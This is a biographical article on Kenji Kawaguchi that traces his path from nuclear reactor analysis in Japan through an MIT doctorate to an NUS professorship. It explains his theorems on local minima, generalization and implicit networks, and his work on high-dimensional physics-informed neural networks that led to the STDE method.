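# Kenji Kawaguchi: from an MIT doctorate to a Presidential Young Professorship in Singapore

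## How did Kawaguchi go from nuclear engineering to a professorship in Singapore?

Kenji Kawaguchi is a Presidential Young Professor in the Department of Computer Science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He leads a group that works on deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. He became known for mathematical results on why training such networks succeeds as often as it does, and later shared a best paper award for a method of solving equations in very many dimensions. He was previously an engineer in Japan, where he worked on the computer analysis of nuclear reactors until 2014.

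Most of the detail about Kawaguchi's early career comes from his own reports to the Funai Foundation, a Japanese organization that promotes information science and supported his studies in America. He sent the reports from June 2014 until after he had finished his doctorate in 2020. They are a good guide to dates, advisers and his thinking at the time, but their claims about the importance of his results deserve more caution because he was writing to his sponsor.

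### Nuclear safety, and a first paper on learning

Kawaguchi (2014), in *留学報告書* ("report on studying abroad"), introduced himself as an employee of CSA Japan (Computer Simulation and Analysis of Japan) on secondment to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). He first considered going to America at university, where his adviser, Akira Namatame, held a master's degree and a doctorate from Stanford, but he decided against it. He reconsidered because of his job, where he kept using clever methods that came from places like MIT or Sandia National Laboratories and heard more than once that the United States was far ahead of Japan in computer science.

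He was already writing about machine learning by then. In 2013 he published a paper on reinforcement learning with Mauricio Araya-López, a researcher in Nancy, France, and gave his affiliation as the BWBP Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Tokyo. Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards. Such a program, or agent, must repeatedly choose between using what it already knows to earn rewards now and trying something unfamiliar that might earn more. A Bayesian agent makes this choice by keeping a probability distribution over how its environment might work and planning with it, taking into account how each action would change that distribution. This resolves the dilemma in principle, but there are so many possible future beliefs that nobody can compute the plan except in special cases.

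An approach that needs less computation ignores future beliefs and makes the agent try uncertain actions by having it expect them to go well. One existing algorithm, BOLT, did this by adding a fixed number of imaginary favourable observations to the real ones. Suppose an action has led to the good outcome once in ten tries. Ten imaginary successes raise the estimated chance from 1/10 to 11/20, which is a large increase, and the user has to guess the right number. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013), in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*, let that number depend on what the agent already believes. Their rule adds few imaginary successes for an outcome that the evidence makes unlikely and more for one that is plausible or still uncertain. With its parameter also set to ten, it would raise the same estimate to only about a third.

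They illustrated the idea with nuclear reactors. Nobody knows the exact probability of an accident, and we may one day think it much higher than we do now, but a planner can ignore futures in which we believe accidents happen every day. The algorithm provably needs fewer samples than its rivals, but its performance is measured against a simplified form of Bayesian planning that the paper itself introduces. The two also found that their greedier agent performs worse than others when its initial beliefs are badly wrong.

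The reactor work was published in 2015, after he had left for MIT. *Application of Bayesian nonparametric models to the uncertainty and sensitivity analysis* (Zheng, Itoh and colleagues, 2015), with Kawaguchi as third author, estimated how much radioactive material would escape in an accident like the one at unit 2 of Fukushima Daiichi, and which uncertain inputs most affected the result. A proper sensitivity analysis needs a great many runs of the simulation code, MELCOR, which is laborious, so the team ran the analysis on a statistical model that approximated MELCOR. The model agreed well with MELCOR in a demonstration with only three uncertain inputs. JAEA connects these inputs with the failure of the fuel's cladding, the collapse of the fuel rods and the scrubbing of radioactive material in a pool of water.

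Kawaguchi's CV from his later Harvard fellowship lists a second reactor paper from 2015, with Jun Ishikawa and Yu Maruyama, on the release of iodine from unit 3 of the same plant. He kept publishing with JAEA colleagues for a while. *Global Continuous Optimization with Error Bound and Fast Convergence* (Kawaguchi, Maruyama and Zheng, 2016) cites work on reactor accidents alongside papers on Bayesian optimization, a way of finding the best setting of a process from few trials. This method is useful when a simulation is too slow to run more than a few times, and it was the subject of his first MIT publication, so his move to MIT looks less abrupt than the job titles suggest.

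### Admission to MIT

English was Kawaguchi's weak point as an applicant. At university he had scored 400 or 500 at most on the TOEIC, a test of working English, which he called a disaster for anyone hoping to study overseas. By September 2013 he had scored 107 out of 120 on the TOEFL, the test that American universities ask for. He applied to six schools that December, while still working, and five accepted him. Around the same time he learned at work that he could take a doctorate at a Japanese university without giving up a job he loved, but after thinking hard about it he chose MIT.

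Kawaguchi (2014) wrote in his next *留学報告書* that the Funai Foundation had paid for two weeks of tutorials on artificial intelligence in Québec on his way to Boston, and then for a week-long robotics course at MIT before term began. He joined the Learning and Intelligent Systems group at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where his advisers were Leslie Pack Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. Kaelbling, an MIT professor who works on machine learning, planning and robots, would also supervise his doctorate.

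In his first year he took courses in machine learning and randomized algorithms, and filled gaps in his mathematics by reading books on functional analysis and measure theory. Kawaguchi (2015) wrote in his June *留学報告書* that he was a full-time student for the first time since middle school. He had also devised a Bayesian optimization method whose error is guaranteed to shrink exponentially with the number of trials. He and both advisers turned it into a paper at the end of 2015, and he received his master's degree in electrical engineering and computer science in 2016.

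### Why he turned to deep learning

None of this was deep learning, and in 2014 he did not expect to work on it. In another *留学報告書*, written in December 2018, Kawaguchi described what changed his mind. He liked the theory of classical machine learning, but whenever he tested it, the machine's performance depended mostly on a choice he had made beforehand. In classical methods, a person fixes the representation, meaning which features of the data the machine will use or how it will measure the similarity of two examples. The machine then learns only how to combine what it is given. He was disappointed that "humans seemed to be doing most of the work instead of the machine".

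A neural network learns the representation as well. It is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. So the earlier layers compute features, the last layer combines them, and training on data adjusts all the weights, or parameters, together.

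Training needs a measure of failure. The loss is a number that says how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, usually averaged over all the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it by small steps. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter and moves a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

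The procedure uses only information about the loss near the current setting, so it can settle near a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves, even when a much better setting exists elsewhere. The goal is to reach a global minimum, where no other setting has a lower loss.

A toy network with two layers, one unit in each and no activation function between them, turns an input x into w₁w₂x. If it is trained on a single example, in which the input 1 should give the output 1, its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at (0, 0), halfway between them. A convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, is never higher midway between two of its lowest points, so this loss is not convex. At (0, 0) the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. But (0, 0) is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because the loss falls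 when both weights rise together and rises when they move in opposite directions. The toy network has no bad local minima, meaning local minima that are not global. When Kawaguchi began his doctorate, whether anything similar held for large networks was known to be a hard question.

Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Deep Learning*, writes that a learning algorithm should do well on the training data and also generalize to data it has not seen. A network with more parameters than examples might simply memorize them, so even a perfect score on the training data would not be enough. According to *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021), the questions that classical learning theory had left unanswered included why non-convex training is surprisingly successful and why such oversized networks generalize well.

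Kawaguchi also had a more tactical reason for choosing these questions. In *博士号取得報告書* ("report on obtaining the doctorate"), he explained that a beginner who finds and solves a new problem must then persuade people that the problem matters. The theory of deep learning was full of problems that everybody already knew were hard, so a solution would need no such defence. He added that his main reason was simply interest in deep learning. The two accounts are broadly consistent, although he wrote both years after the decision.

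He pursued the theory alongside other projects, as his adviser recommended, but noticed a drawback. One professor said he knew Kawaguchi's work but was thinking of a paper in another field, and it took the two of them a while to realize they were talking about different things.

Kawaguchi's thesis, *On optimization and scalability in deep learning* (2020), combined seven published papers of which he was first author, mostly about when local minima and saddle points obstruct training. He defended it in July 2020, and MIT dates the degree to September. Kaelbling was his adviser, and the other committee members were Suvrit Sra and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer in Montreal who had already written papers with Kawaguchi.

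### Two offers and a postponed start

Kawaguchi finished when he did partly because he had job offers from NUS and a prestigious American university that he does not name. Once he had both, he withdrew from the other searches, some at Ivy League universities, because he had heard that hiring committees want uninterested candidates to drop out early.

Then, he wrote, he slept badly and realized he had no idea what American professors do. He read about the job and asked friends who were postdocs and assistant professors. They described fierce, time-consuming competition for research grants, in which connections helped. This changed how he saw the NUS offer. The American university wanted him as an assistant professor on terms that already surprised him, but NUS was offering a Presidential Young Professorship, with a better title and more research money.

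Kawaguchi says that life outside work, not money, decided his choice. Every university had so many strengths in research and teaching that he could not choose on those grounds alone. This rests only on his own account, though he had little reason to play down his new employer's generosity. He also chose not to bargain, despite the American custom, because he would have been negotiating with busy professors.

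His only request was to start later. He vaguely felt he should spend some time as a postdoc under a professor in Harvard's mathematics department, and the pandemic made 2020 a bad year to move to another continent. Harvard made him an offer after only emails and paperwork. NUS replied that it would have liked him to come that year but could wait until the next. He spent 2020 to 2021 as a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, where he continued his work on the theory of deep learning. His mentor was the mathematician Horng-Tzer Yau, to whose group he had given a talk in 2019.

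Kawaguchi was also invited to a programme on the mathematics of deep learning that the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge, England, was planning. Heilbronn Institute's *INI Workshop* (2021) gives its dates as 1 July to 17 December 2021 and lists participation as by invitation only. Kutyniok was one of the five organisers. The programme overlapped with Kawaguchi's first months in Singapore, so he asked NUS whether he could go, taking care not to sound demanding, and NUS agreed.

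It is unclear whether Kawaguchi went to Cambridge. His CV from the Harvard years says only that the organisers invited him onto the participant list. His later NUS page lists Cambridge, autumn 2021, under "Invited research visits", and his staff profile at the university's school of computing, NUS Computing, calls him one of 77 invited participants. Neither wording rules out his having stayed in Singapore. The Isaac Newton Institute's *MDL Short Final Report* describes a programme split by the pandemic, with about 30 people attending its workshops in person and more than 50 online, but does not name the ordinary participants. He was certainly invited, but a stay in Cambridge is likely at best, and he may have taken part online.

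### The Presidential Young Professorship

Despite the title, a Presidential Young Professor is an assistant professor on the tenure track, so permanent employment depends on a later review. Its funding sets the post apart. NUS's *Presidential Young Professorship* (2025) offers a start-up research grant of up to 1 million Singapore dollars and scholarships for hiring doctoral students. It also offers 250,000 dollars in "white space" funding, which the professor can spend more freely. Holders can also compete for a national fellowship worth up to 3 million dollars over five years.

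One of NUS's engineering departments gives more detailed rules in *Presidential Young Professorship* (2023). The scheme is open to people finishing a doctorate or postdoctoral training, and to NUS assistant professors still on their first contract. Applicants send at least two letters from outside reviewers. For those who advance, the department prepares a one-page case that covers the candidate's ambition and best first-author paper, and compares the candidate with peers at places such as MIT, ETH Zurich and Tokyo. Only experimental science qualifies for the full million dollars; the limit for other scientific fields is 500,000 dollars. These terms are later than Kawaguchi's 2020 offer, so they show the kind of package he accepted but not its exact size. As a theorist, he may well have been subject to the lower limit.

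The Presidential Young Professorship is also not especially rare. NUS's *List of Awardees* has 145 entries going back to 2014, including a historian and a financial economist. When Kawaguchi arrived, an NUS Computing poster in a file dated September 2021 introduced seven new computer science faculty members, five of them Presidential Young Professors. He still held the title in September 2026, five years into the job.

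## What did he prove about deep learning at MIT and Harvard?

Most of Kawaguchi's theorems from these years are about optimization, which is how a computer can find the best setting of many parameters without trying every setting. His first result at MIT was for problems with only a few parameters. Neural networks have millions, so he looked for helpful structure in their loss.

### Finding a maximum in few trials

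Suppose an engineer wants the input x that makes f(x) as large as possible, but can learn about f only by running one slow simulation at a time. After N trials, the regret is the gap between the true maximum and the best value found so far. Bayesian optimization tries to reduce the regret by using a statistical model of f, which predicts the value at every untried input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A common rule is to try next the input with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the prediction plus some multiple of the uncertainty. Finding that input is also a hard optimization problem, and the computer has to solve it before every trial.

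Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez eliminated this inner problem in *Bayesian Optimization with Exponential Convergence* (2016), work they had presented in 2015 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their algorithm divides the range of possible inputs into boxes, tries the centre of each and splits the promising boxes into three. It looks for promising boxes of every size and uses the statistical model only to discard some of them, so a poor model does less harm.

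Exponential convergence means that after N trials, the regret is at most a constant times λᴺ, for some λ below 1. If λ were 0.9, every seven additional trials would cut this limit by about half. If the limit were instead proportional to 1/N, halving it would require doubling the total number of trials. An earlier method had also achieved an exponential rate, but its sampling procedure was too demanding to use.

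In tests, the algorithm generally found better values than the four methods it was compared with. On one standard two-input function, it took about 6 seconds of computing time, while two conventional methods each took more than 1,100. But λ can approach 1 as the number of inputs grows, which makes the guarantee very weak for problems the size of a neural network. Researchers are still studying whether methods that keep the inner problem should solve it thoroughly. *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization* (2025), which cites the MIT paper, examines this question.

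### Linear networks have no poor local minima

A deep linear network has no activation functions. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, so with H hidden layers its output is

W_{H+1} W_H … W₂ W₁ x

The product of these matrices is a single matrix, so a network with extra layers can still represent only linear functions. But the extra layers make the loss non-convex, which is why theorists use such networks as a simplified model of nonlinear ones. In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved that, under certain conditions, every local minimum is global for linear networks with one hidden layer. They conjectured that the same holds for deeper linear networks.

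Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved the conjecture for the squared error, with any number of layers of any width. He needed only mild conditions on the data, such as that no input is an exact combination of the others. A critical point is a setting where the slope is zero in every direction. His four results are:

1. The loss is neither convex nor concave.
2. It has no poor local minima, because all of them are global.
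3. All the other critical points are saddle points, so there are no local maxima.
4. At a saddle point the loss curves downward in at least one direction, provided that the product W_H … W₂ has the highest rank that the narrowest hidden layer allows.

The condition in the fourth result always holds for networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks have "bad" saddle points, where the loss has no downward curvature.

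The toy network from the previous section shows the difference. With the loss halved and the weights renamed a and b, the loss is L = (ab − 1)²/2, and its slopes are b(ab − 1) and a(ab − 1). Both slopes are zero only on the curve ab = 1, where the loss is zero, and at the origin, where it is 1/2. At the origin, the second derivatives with respect to a alone and b alone are zero, but the mixed one is −1. The curvature is therefore −1 along the diagonal a = b and +1 along a = −b, so the origin is a saddle point, and moving away from it along a = b lowers the loss.

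With one more layer the loss is L = (abc − 1)²/2, and all the second derivatives vanish at the origin. The loss still falls along the line a = b = c = t, where it equals (t³ − 1)²/2, as t rises from zero. But it falls much more slowly at first than it does with two factors. When all the weights are 0.01, the slope for each weight is about 0.01 with two factors and 0.0001 with three, so gradient descent moves a hundred times more slowly with three.

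The same example shows the main trick of the proof. If we move from the origin by changing a slightly while keeping b and c at zero, the loss remains exactly 1/2. At the new point, the loss curves downward in a direction that changes b and c together. So there are lower values arbitrarily close to the origin, and the origin cannot be a local minimum, although we could not tell this from the second derivatives there. Kawaguchi used small changes of this kind, which leave the loss the same, to handle the general case.

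NeurIPS selected the paper for an oral presentation, as it did for 2% of submissions, according to Kawaguchi's publication list. In *On Deep Learning*, a memo to the Funai Foundation, Kawaguchi (2016) warned that the absence of poor local minima does not make training easy, because bad saddle points, plateaus and ill-conditioning (a loss much steeper in some directions than in others) can all slow it down. People may then wrongly conclude that training is stuck in a poor local minimum.

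### Nonlinear networks do have them

Practical networks are nonlinear. Many use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the weights along the path if all its units are active, and zero otherwise.

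Kawaguchi assumed that every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs and the weights. If we average over this randomness, the network behaves like a linear one and all four results still hold. This was progress on an open problem that Anna Choromanska and colleagues had posed in 2015. They had used seven assumptions to study the loss of nonlinear networks, and he needed only weaker versions of two of them.

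The independence assumption removes the nonlinearity. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are active, which is how the network can represent functions that a linear one cannot. Kawaguchi called the assumption unrealistic. His theorem holds for linear networks, but it does not explain why nonlinear ones train well.

Others soon showed that Kawaguchi's conclusion fails for ReLU networks. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks trained to imitate another network of the same form, so that a perfect solution exists. They gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima can occur with 6 to 20 hidden units, even when the inputs follow a simple bell-shaped distribution.

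Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved a more general result in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*. They showed that a ReLU network with one output and a single hidden layer of at least two units has infinitely many bad local minima whenever the training inputs are distinct and no linear model fits the data perfectly. Almost every practical dataset meets these conditions. Sra was later on Kawaguchi's thesis committee.

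They start with the best linear fit to the data and choose the weights so that every hidden unit receives a positive input for every training example. ReLU then has no effect, and the network computes the linear fit. A small change in the weights leaves all units active, so the network stays linear and cannot improve. A larger change can switch some units off for some examples and reach a lower loss.

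This settles whether bad minima exist, but not whether training ends up in them. Safran and Shamir's experiments are more worrying, because the chance of hitting a bad minimum was quite high and grew with the size of the network. They also found that mild over-parameterization, or giving the network somewhat more units than the task requires, seemed to reduce the bad minima drastically.

### Weaker guarantees for more realistic networks

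Kawaguchi's later theorems give weaker guarantees but apply to networks closer to those used in practice. One approach was to compare a local minimum with the best classical model instead of with the best possible network.

Residual networks, or ResNets, have skip connections, which carry the output of one layer past the next layers and add it back in further on. Ohad Shamir had proved in 2018 that, in a certain type of ResNet with one output, no local minimum is worse than the best linear model of the same input features. He left open whether this holds with several outputs, as when a network must choose between ten kinds of image. Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018), in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*, proved that it does. Their network computes

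W(x + V z(x, θ))

where x holds the input features and z is the output of nonlinear layers of any depth. At every local minimum, the loss equals that of the best linear model that can use both x and z. The extra features can lower the loss but never raise it.

An ordinary ReLU network has no such guarantee. If all its hidden units are inactive on every training example, its output is zero and small changes to the weights leave it at zero, even if a linear model would have done well. A skip connection lets the input bypass the inactive units. The guarantee is modest, since a minimum that only matches a linear model would satisfy it, and nothing ensures that z contains useful features. The theorem also assumes that every entry of V can vary freely, which excludes some practical designs. Shamir had also asked about approximately stationary points, which Kawaguchi and Bengio did not cover.

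Kawaguchi also studied how local minima change as a network grows. In *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning* (2018), he, Kaelbling and Jiaoyang Huang, a mathematician at Harvard, found a formula for the loss at a local minimum of a ReLU network. It starts from the loss of a network that always outputs zero and subtracts a term for each hidden unit and one for the output layer. Each term measures how much of the desired output that unit or layer accounts for beyond the terms already counted, so wider and deeper networks have more chances to lower the loss. But a redundant unit contributes nothing, and the terms depend on the weights at the minimum, so the formula generally can't be used to predict how good a minimum will be.

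The three computed the formula for networks of various sizes on artificial data and three sets of images. Its value tended to fall as depth and width increased, both before and after training. This gives only partial support, because they evaluated the formula at random starting weights and after 40 passes through the data, not at known local minima. The formula also requires the loss to be smooth at the minimum, and ReLU networks have kinks. Even rare kinks can matter, because a minimum can be at one. For example, the function |θ| has its only kink and its only minimum at zero.

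These theorems describe the shape of the loss but not the path that training takes, which Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) studied in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*. Others had already proved that gradient descent reaches a global minimum if a network is large enough, but for deep networks their proofs required the number of parameters to grow at least with the eighth power of the number of training examples. For 50,000 images, this is about 4 × 10³⁷ parameters. In Kawaguchi and Huang's experiments, an 18-layer ResNet with 11 million parameters fitted datasets of that size perfectly.

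They proved that a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of examples is enough, with high probability over the random starting weights. They also showed that this number can't be reduced much, because no such guarantee can cover every dataset if there are fewer parameters than the number of examples times the number of outputs. However, the theorem establishes only that some suitable architecture of each size exists, with suitable step sizes, not that the 18-layer ResNet is one of them. It also requires smooth activation functions, which can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes but do not include it.

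Optimizing neural networks in general does not scale to large problems. The seven papers in Kawaguchi's thesis together respond to this difficulty with guarantees for particular kinds of network, first for local minima and other critical points and then for the points that gradient descent finds. The thesis also presents a single theory that covers several architectures. Kawaguchi concluded in his abstract that the problem of scale is avoidable with "various useful architectures in practice". This is somewhat optimistic, since several of the theorems apply only to idealized versions of those architectures.

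### Why can a network that memorizes also generalize?

The generalization gap is the expected loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Classical theory bounds this gap using the capacity of the whole class of functions that the model could have learned. If the class is too limited to fit random noise, a low loss on the training data is evidence of a low loss on new data. But in 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues reported that successful networks could memorize images with random labels. The same networks did well on new images after training on the correct labels, so low capacity could not explain why they generalized.

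In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) pointed out that this is also true of linear models. For example, if a linear model has two features that always equal x, and the right answer is also x, then the weights 1 and 0 give the right answer, but so do 1,001 and −1,000. The second pair is enormous and far from the first, yet it predicts new data perfectly. They proved a general version of this: a linear model with more parameters than examples can fit any training labels, and can also have tiny training and test errors with weights as large as we like.

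They argued that the paradox comes from mixing two kinds of question. Classical theory gives guarantees that cover many possible problems at once, including the worst. In an experiment, the gap depends only on one dataset, one source of data and one trained network, not on what other functions the network could have learned or how it would have behaved on other data. A rich class of functions can therefore be bad in the worst case and still contain one that does well on real photographs.

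This removes the contradiction, but it is close to a restatement of what the gap means. It does not explain why gradient descent finds one of the good functions, and we cannot calculate the gap from its definition because we never know the true source of the data. Kawaguchi and his colleagues recognized that more was needed and posed a harder open problem, which was to explain the gap for a given network and dataset without reference to the class. They offered a partial solution for ReLU networks with squared error, and also derived limits on the gap that use the error on separate validation data. The paper became a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book in 2022.

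### Networks of infinite depth

At Harvard, Kawaguchi returned to optimization, this time for networks with implicit layers. An ordinary layer computes its output by a fixed sequence of steps, while an implicit layer's output is the solution of an equation. For example, if we start from zero and repeatedly halve the number and add 1, we get 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Solving z = z/2 + 1 gives 2 directly. In 2019 Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun used this idea in the deep equilibrium model, which acts like an infinite stack of identical layers but needs much less memory.

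Kawaguchi (2021), in *On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning*, analysed a simplified version whose layer solves

z = γ σ(A) z + φ(x)

Here φ(x) is a fixed set of features, A is a matrix of trainable weights and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The function σ turns each column of A into positive numbers that add up to 1, which ensures that the equation has a solution. A second trainable matrix, B, converts z into the output.

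The loss is not convex in A and B, but Kawaguchi proved that training approaches the global minimum from any starting point and that the remaining error shrinks exponentially with time. The proof assumes squared error, a mild condition on the features, and gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The layer can have any width, whereas much of the earlier theory required extremely wide networks.

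The main limitation is that the solution z is a linear function of φ(x), so ordinary linear regression on the same features can reach an equally low training loss. Any advantage must come from which of the solutions with equally low loss the training reaches. In Kawaguchi's experiments, the model predicted new data better than linear models and ReLU networks did, but he had generated the correct answers with a model of the same kind, which favoured it.

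Others extended the theorem to nonlinear layers. *A global convergence theory for deep ReLU implicit networks via over-parameterization* (2021) cites it as the result for the linear case and proves convergence with ReLU, but requires very wide layers. *Gradient Descent Optimizes Infinite-Depth ReLU Implicit Networks with Linear Widths* (2022) reduces the necessary width from the square of the number of training examples to a multiple of that number.

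## How did work with George Karniadakis lead towards a NeurIPS best paper?

While still at MIT, Kawaguchi began working with George Karniadakis, an applied mathematician at Brown University who uses neural networks to solve the equations of physics. This brought Kawaguchi back to physical simulation, which had been his job in Japan. Two papers they wrote together in 2023 contain much of the method in a paper that won a NeurIPS best paper award a year later, although Karniadakis was not a co-author of that paper.

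### Training a network to satisfy an equation

A partial differential equation relates an unknown function of several variables to its rates of change. Many such equations involve the Laplacian, which is the sum of the function's second derivatives with respect to each variable:

Δu = ∂²u/∂x₁² + ∂²u/∂x₂² + … + ∂²u/∂x_d²

Poisson's equation, Δu = R, gives the value of this sum at every point. The task is to find u from R and from the values g that u takes on the boundary. Conventional methods usually compute u on a grid. In 2019 Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and Karniadakis published a journal paper on an alternative, the physics-informed neural network (PINN). The network takes a point as its input and outputs an estimate of u there. Nobody needs to know the right answers inside the region, because the equation itself provides the loss:

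loss = average of (Δu − R)² at points inside the region + average of (u − g)² at points on its boundary

Suppose the equation is u″ = 2 between 0 and 1, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The function u = x matches both boundary values, but its second derivative is zero, so the first part of the loss is (0 − 2)² = 4. The true solution, u = x², makes both parts zero.

The computer finds the derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer and is exact apart from rounding. This requires a smooth activation function such as tanh, so ReLU is unsuitable.

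### Trainable slopes and divided regions

PINNs often train slowly. Jagtap and Karniadakis (2019), in *Adaptive activation functions accelerate convergence in deep and physics-informed neural networks*, let training adjust the steepness of the activation function σ. If s is a unit's weighted sum, the unit outputs

σ(n a s)

where n is a fixed scaling factor and a is one more trainable parameter, shared by the whole network. Kawaguchi's name is not on this preprint, but he was a co-author of the version published in 2020.

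In *Locally adaptive activation functions with slope recovery term*, Jagtap, Kawaguchi and Karniadakis (2019) then gave each layer or each unit its own slope and added a term to the loss to encourage steep slopes. In one test, a network estimated an unknown number in a Poisson equation from the equation's solutions. The error was 10.1% with a fixed activation function, 1.7% with one slope for the whole network, 0.7% with one per layer and 1.5% with one per unit.

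They also proved that gradient descent can't settle in a poor local minimum if the step sizes are suitable and the starting loss is low enough. But the proof assumes that the error at each point depends only on the network's output at that point. This is true of ordinary curve fitting, but a differential equation contains derivatives, which also depend on nearby outputs, so the theorem does not obviously cover the PINNs for which they designed the method.

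Another way to help a PINN is to split the region into pieces, train a separate network on each and add loss terms that make neighbouring networks' outputs match where the pieces meet. Hu, Jagtap and colleagues (2021) analysed when this is worthwhile in *When Do Extended Physics-Informed Neural Networks (XPINNs) Improve Generalization?*, published in a SIAM journal in 2022. Each piece of the solution is simpler than the whole, but each network also has fewer training points and can overfit them more easily. In tests on five equations, splitting sometimes helped, sometimes made little difference and sometimes did harm. The first author, Zheyuan Hu, was a student at NUS and also led the next papers with Karniadakis.

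### Why many dimensions are expensive

An equation's dimension is its number of variables. An equation for pricing a financial option can have one variable for each asset, and the Schrödinger equation of quantum physics has three for each particle. A grid with ten points per variable needs 10²⁰ points for only 20 variables.

A PINN trains on randomly chosen points instead of a grid, but it still needs derivatives at each point. A function of d variables has d² second derivatives and d⁴ fourth derivatives, so a function of a million variables has 10¹² and 10²⁴. The Laplacian uses only d of the second derivatives, but standard software calculates each of them separately. Higher-order derivatives also take longer to calculate, because the software gets each order by differentiating its calculation of the previous one. Each repetition doubles the length of the calculation, so a derivative of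 order k takes about 2ᵏ⁻¹ times as long as a first derivative.

*Tackling the Curse of Dimensionality with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Hu, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) addressed the number of variables but not the doubling. Its method, stochastic dimension gradient descent (SDGD), picks a few variables at random at each training step, computes only their second derivatives and scales up the sum. If it picks 100 variables out of 100,000, it multiplies the sum by 1,000. Any one estimate may be far off, but the estimates are right on average, and training takes thousands of steps. SDGD solved equations with 100,000 variables in 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

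Later that year, *Hutchinson Trace Estimation for High-Dimensional and High-Order Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems for some common equations by replacing random variables with random directions and computing the derivative along each direction with a faster method. Zekun Shi, who shared first authorship with Hu, later became the first author of the prizewinning paper.

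### How the estimator works

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Taylor Derivative Estimator*, extended these ideas to derivatives of any order and combination. For the Laplacian, one version of the estimator (STDE) works as follows:

1. Pick a random direction in which every entry is +1 or −1.
2. Compute the second derivative of the network's output along that direction, in one forward pass.
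3. Do the same for a few other directions and average the results.

The function f = x² + 3y² + xy has second derivatives of 2 and 6 with respect to x and y, so its Laplacian is 8. If we move from the origin in the direction (1, 1), so that x = y = t, then f = t² + 3t² + t² = 5t², whose second derivative is 10. In the direction (1, −1), f = 3t² and the second derivative is 6. The average of 10 and 6 equals the Laplacian, 8, because the xy term adds 2 in one direction and subtracts 2 in the other.

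The single forward pass relies on Taylor-mode automatic differentiation, an existing technique. As the input moves along a line, every number inside the network becomes a function of t. Each unit passes on its value together with its first and second derivatives with respect to t. If s is the unit's weighted sum, these are

σ(s),  σ′(s)s′  and  σ″(s)(s′)² + σ′(s)s″

The next layer does the same with the numbers it receives, and the last layer outputs the derivative along the chosen direction. The program never builds the full table of d² second derivatives. For a derivative of order k, the work grows with k² instead of doubling with each order.

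Some equations contain mixed derivatives, such as ∂³u/∂x²∂y, which differentiating along a single straight line cannot isolate. STDE can find these by moving the input along a curve. If x changes by t²/2 and y by t³/6, the seventh derivative with respect to t contains only the term with two changes in x and one in y, because 2 + 2 + 3 is the only way to make 7 out of twos and threes. Dividing that seventh derivative by 105 gives the mixed derivative. Shi and colleagues described a general procedure for finding such curves, which is the main advance over the two 2023 papers.

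They recommend moving along one randomly chosen axis at a time by default, as SDGD does. In the example above, the axes give 2 and 6. We double each because we sample only one of the two variables, and the average of 4 and 12 is again 8. Which choice is noisier depends on the function. For −x² + y², every direction with entries of ±1 gives exactly the right Laplacian, zero, while single axes give −4 or 4 after doubling. For xy, only the single axes are exact.

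Axes have the advantage of working for every equation. If we want ∂⁴f/∂x⁴ + ∂⁴f/∂y⁴, the fourth derivative along (1, 1) also includes the mixed derivative ∂⁴f/∂x²∂y². The fourth derivative along (1, −1) includes it with the same sign, so averaging the two does not remove it.

### A million dimensions in eight minutes

The main experiments used the Allen–Cahn equation, Δu + u − u³ = f, on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. With 100,000 variables, Shi and colleagues measured the following:

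| Method | Training steps per second | Memory | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD, original version in PyTorch | 0.23 | 32.8 GB | 0.22% |
| SDGD, parallel version in JAX | 29.2 | 4.9 GB | 0.16% |
| STDE, 100 axes per step | 156.9 | 1.1 GB | 0.26% |
| STDE, 16 axes per step | 283.3 | 1.1 GB | 0.15% |

The paper's reported speed-up of more than 1,000 times compares the last row with the first. Most of it comes from better programming. Rewriting SDGD for JAX, a different software library, and processing the sampled variables in parallel made it 127 times faster. STDE was about ten times faster than this rewritten SDGD when it used 16 axes, and about five times faster when it used the same number of axes as SDGD.

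With a million variables, STDE was the only method tested that did not run out of memory. Using 16 axes per step, it completed 10,000 training steps in just under eight minutes and needed 6.3 GB. With 100 axes, it would take about twelve minutes. The team also solved a version with five million variables in around half an hour by sharing weights in the network's first layer.

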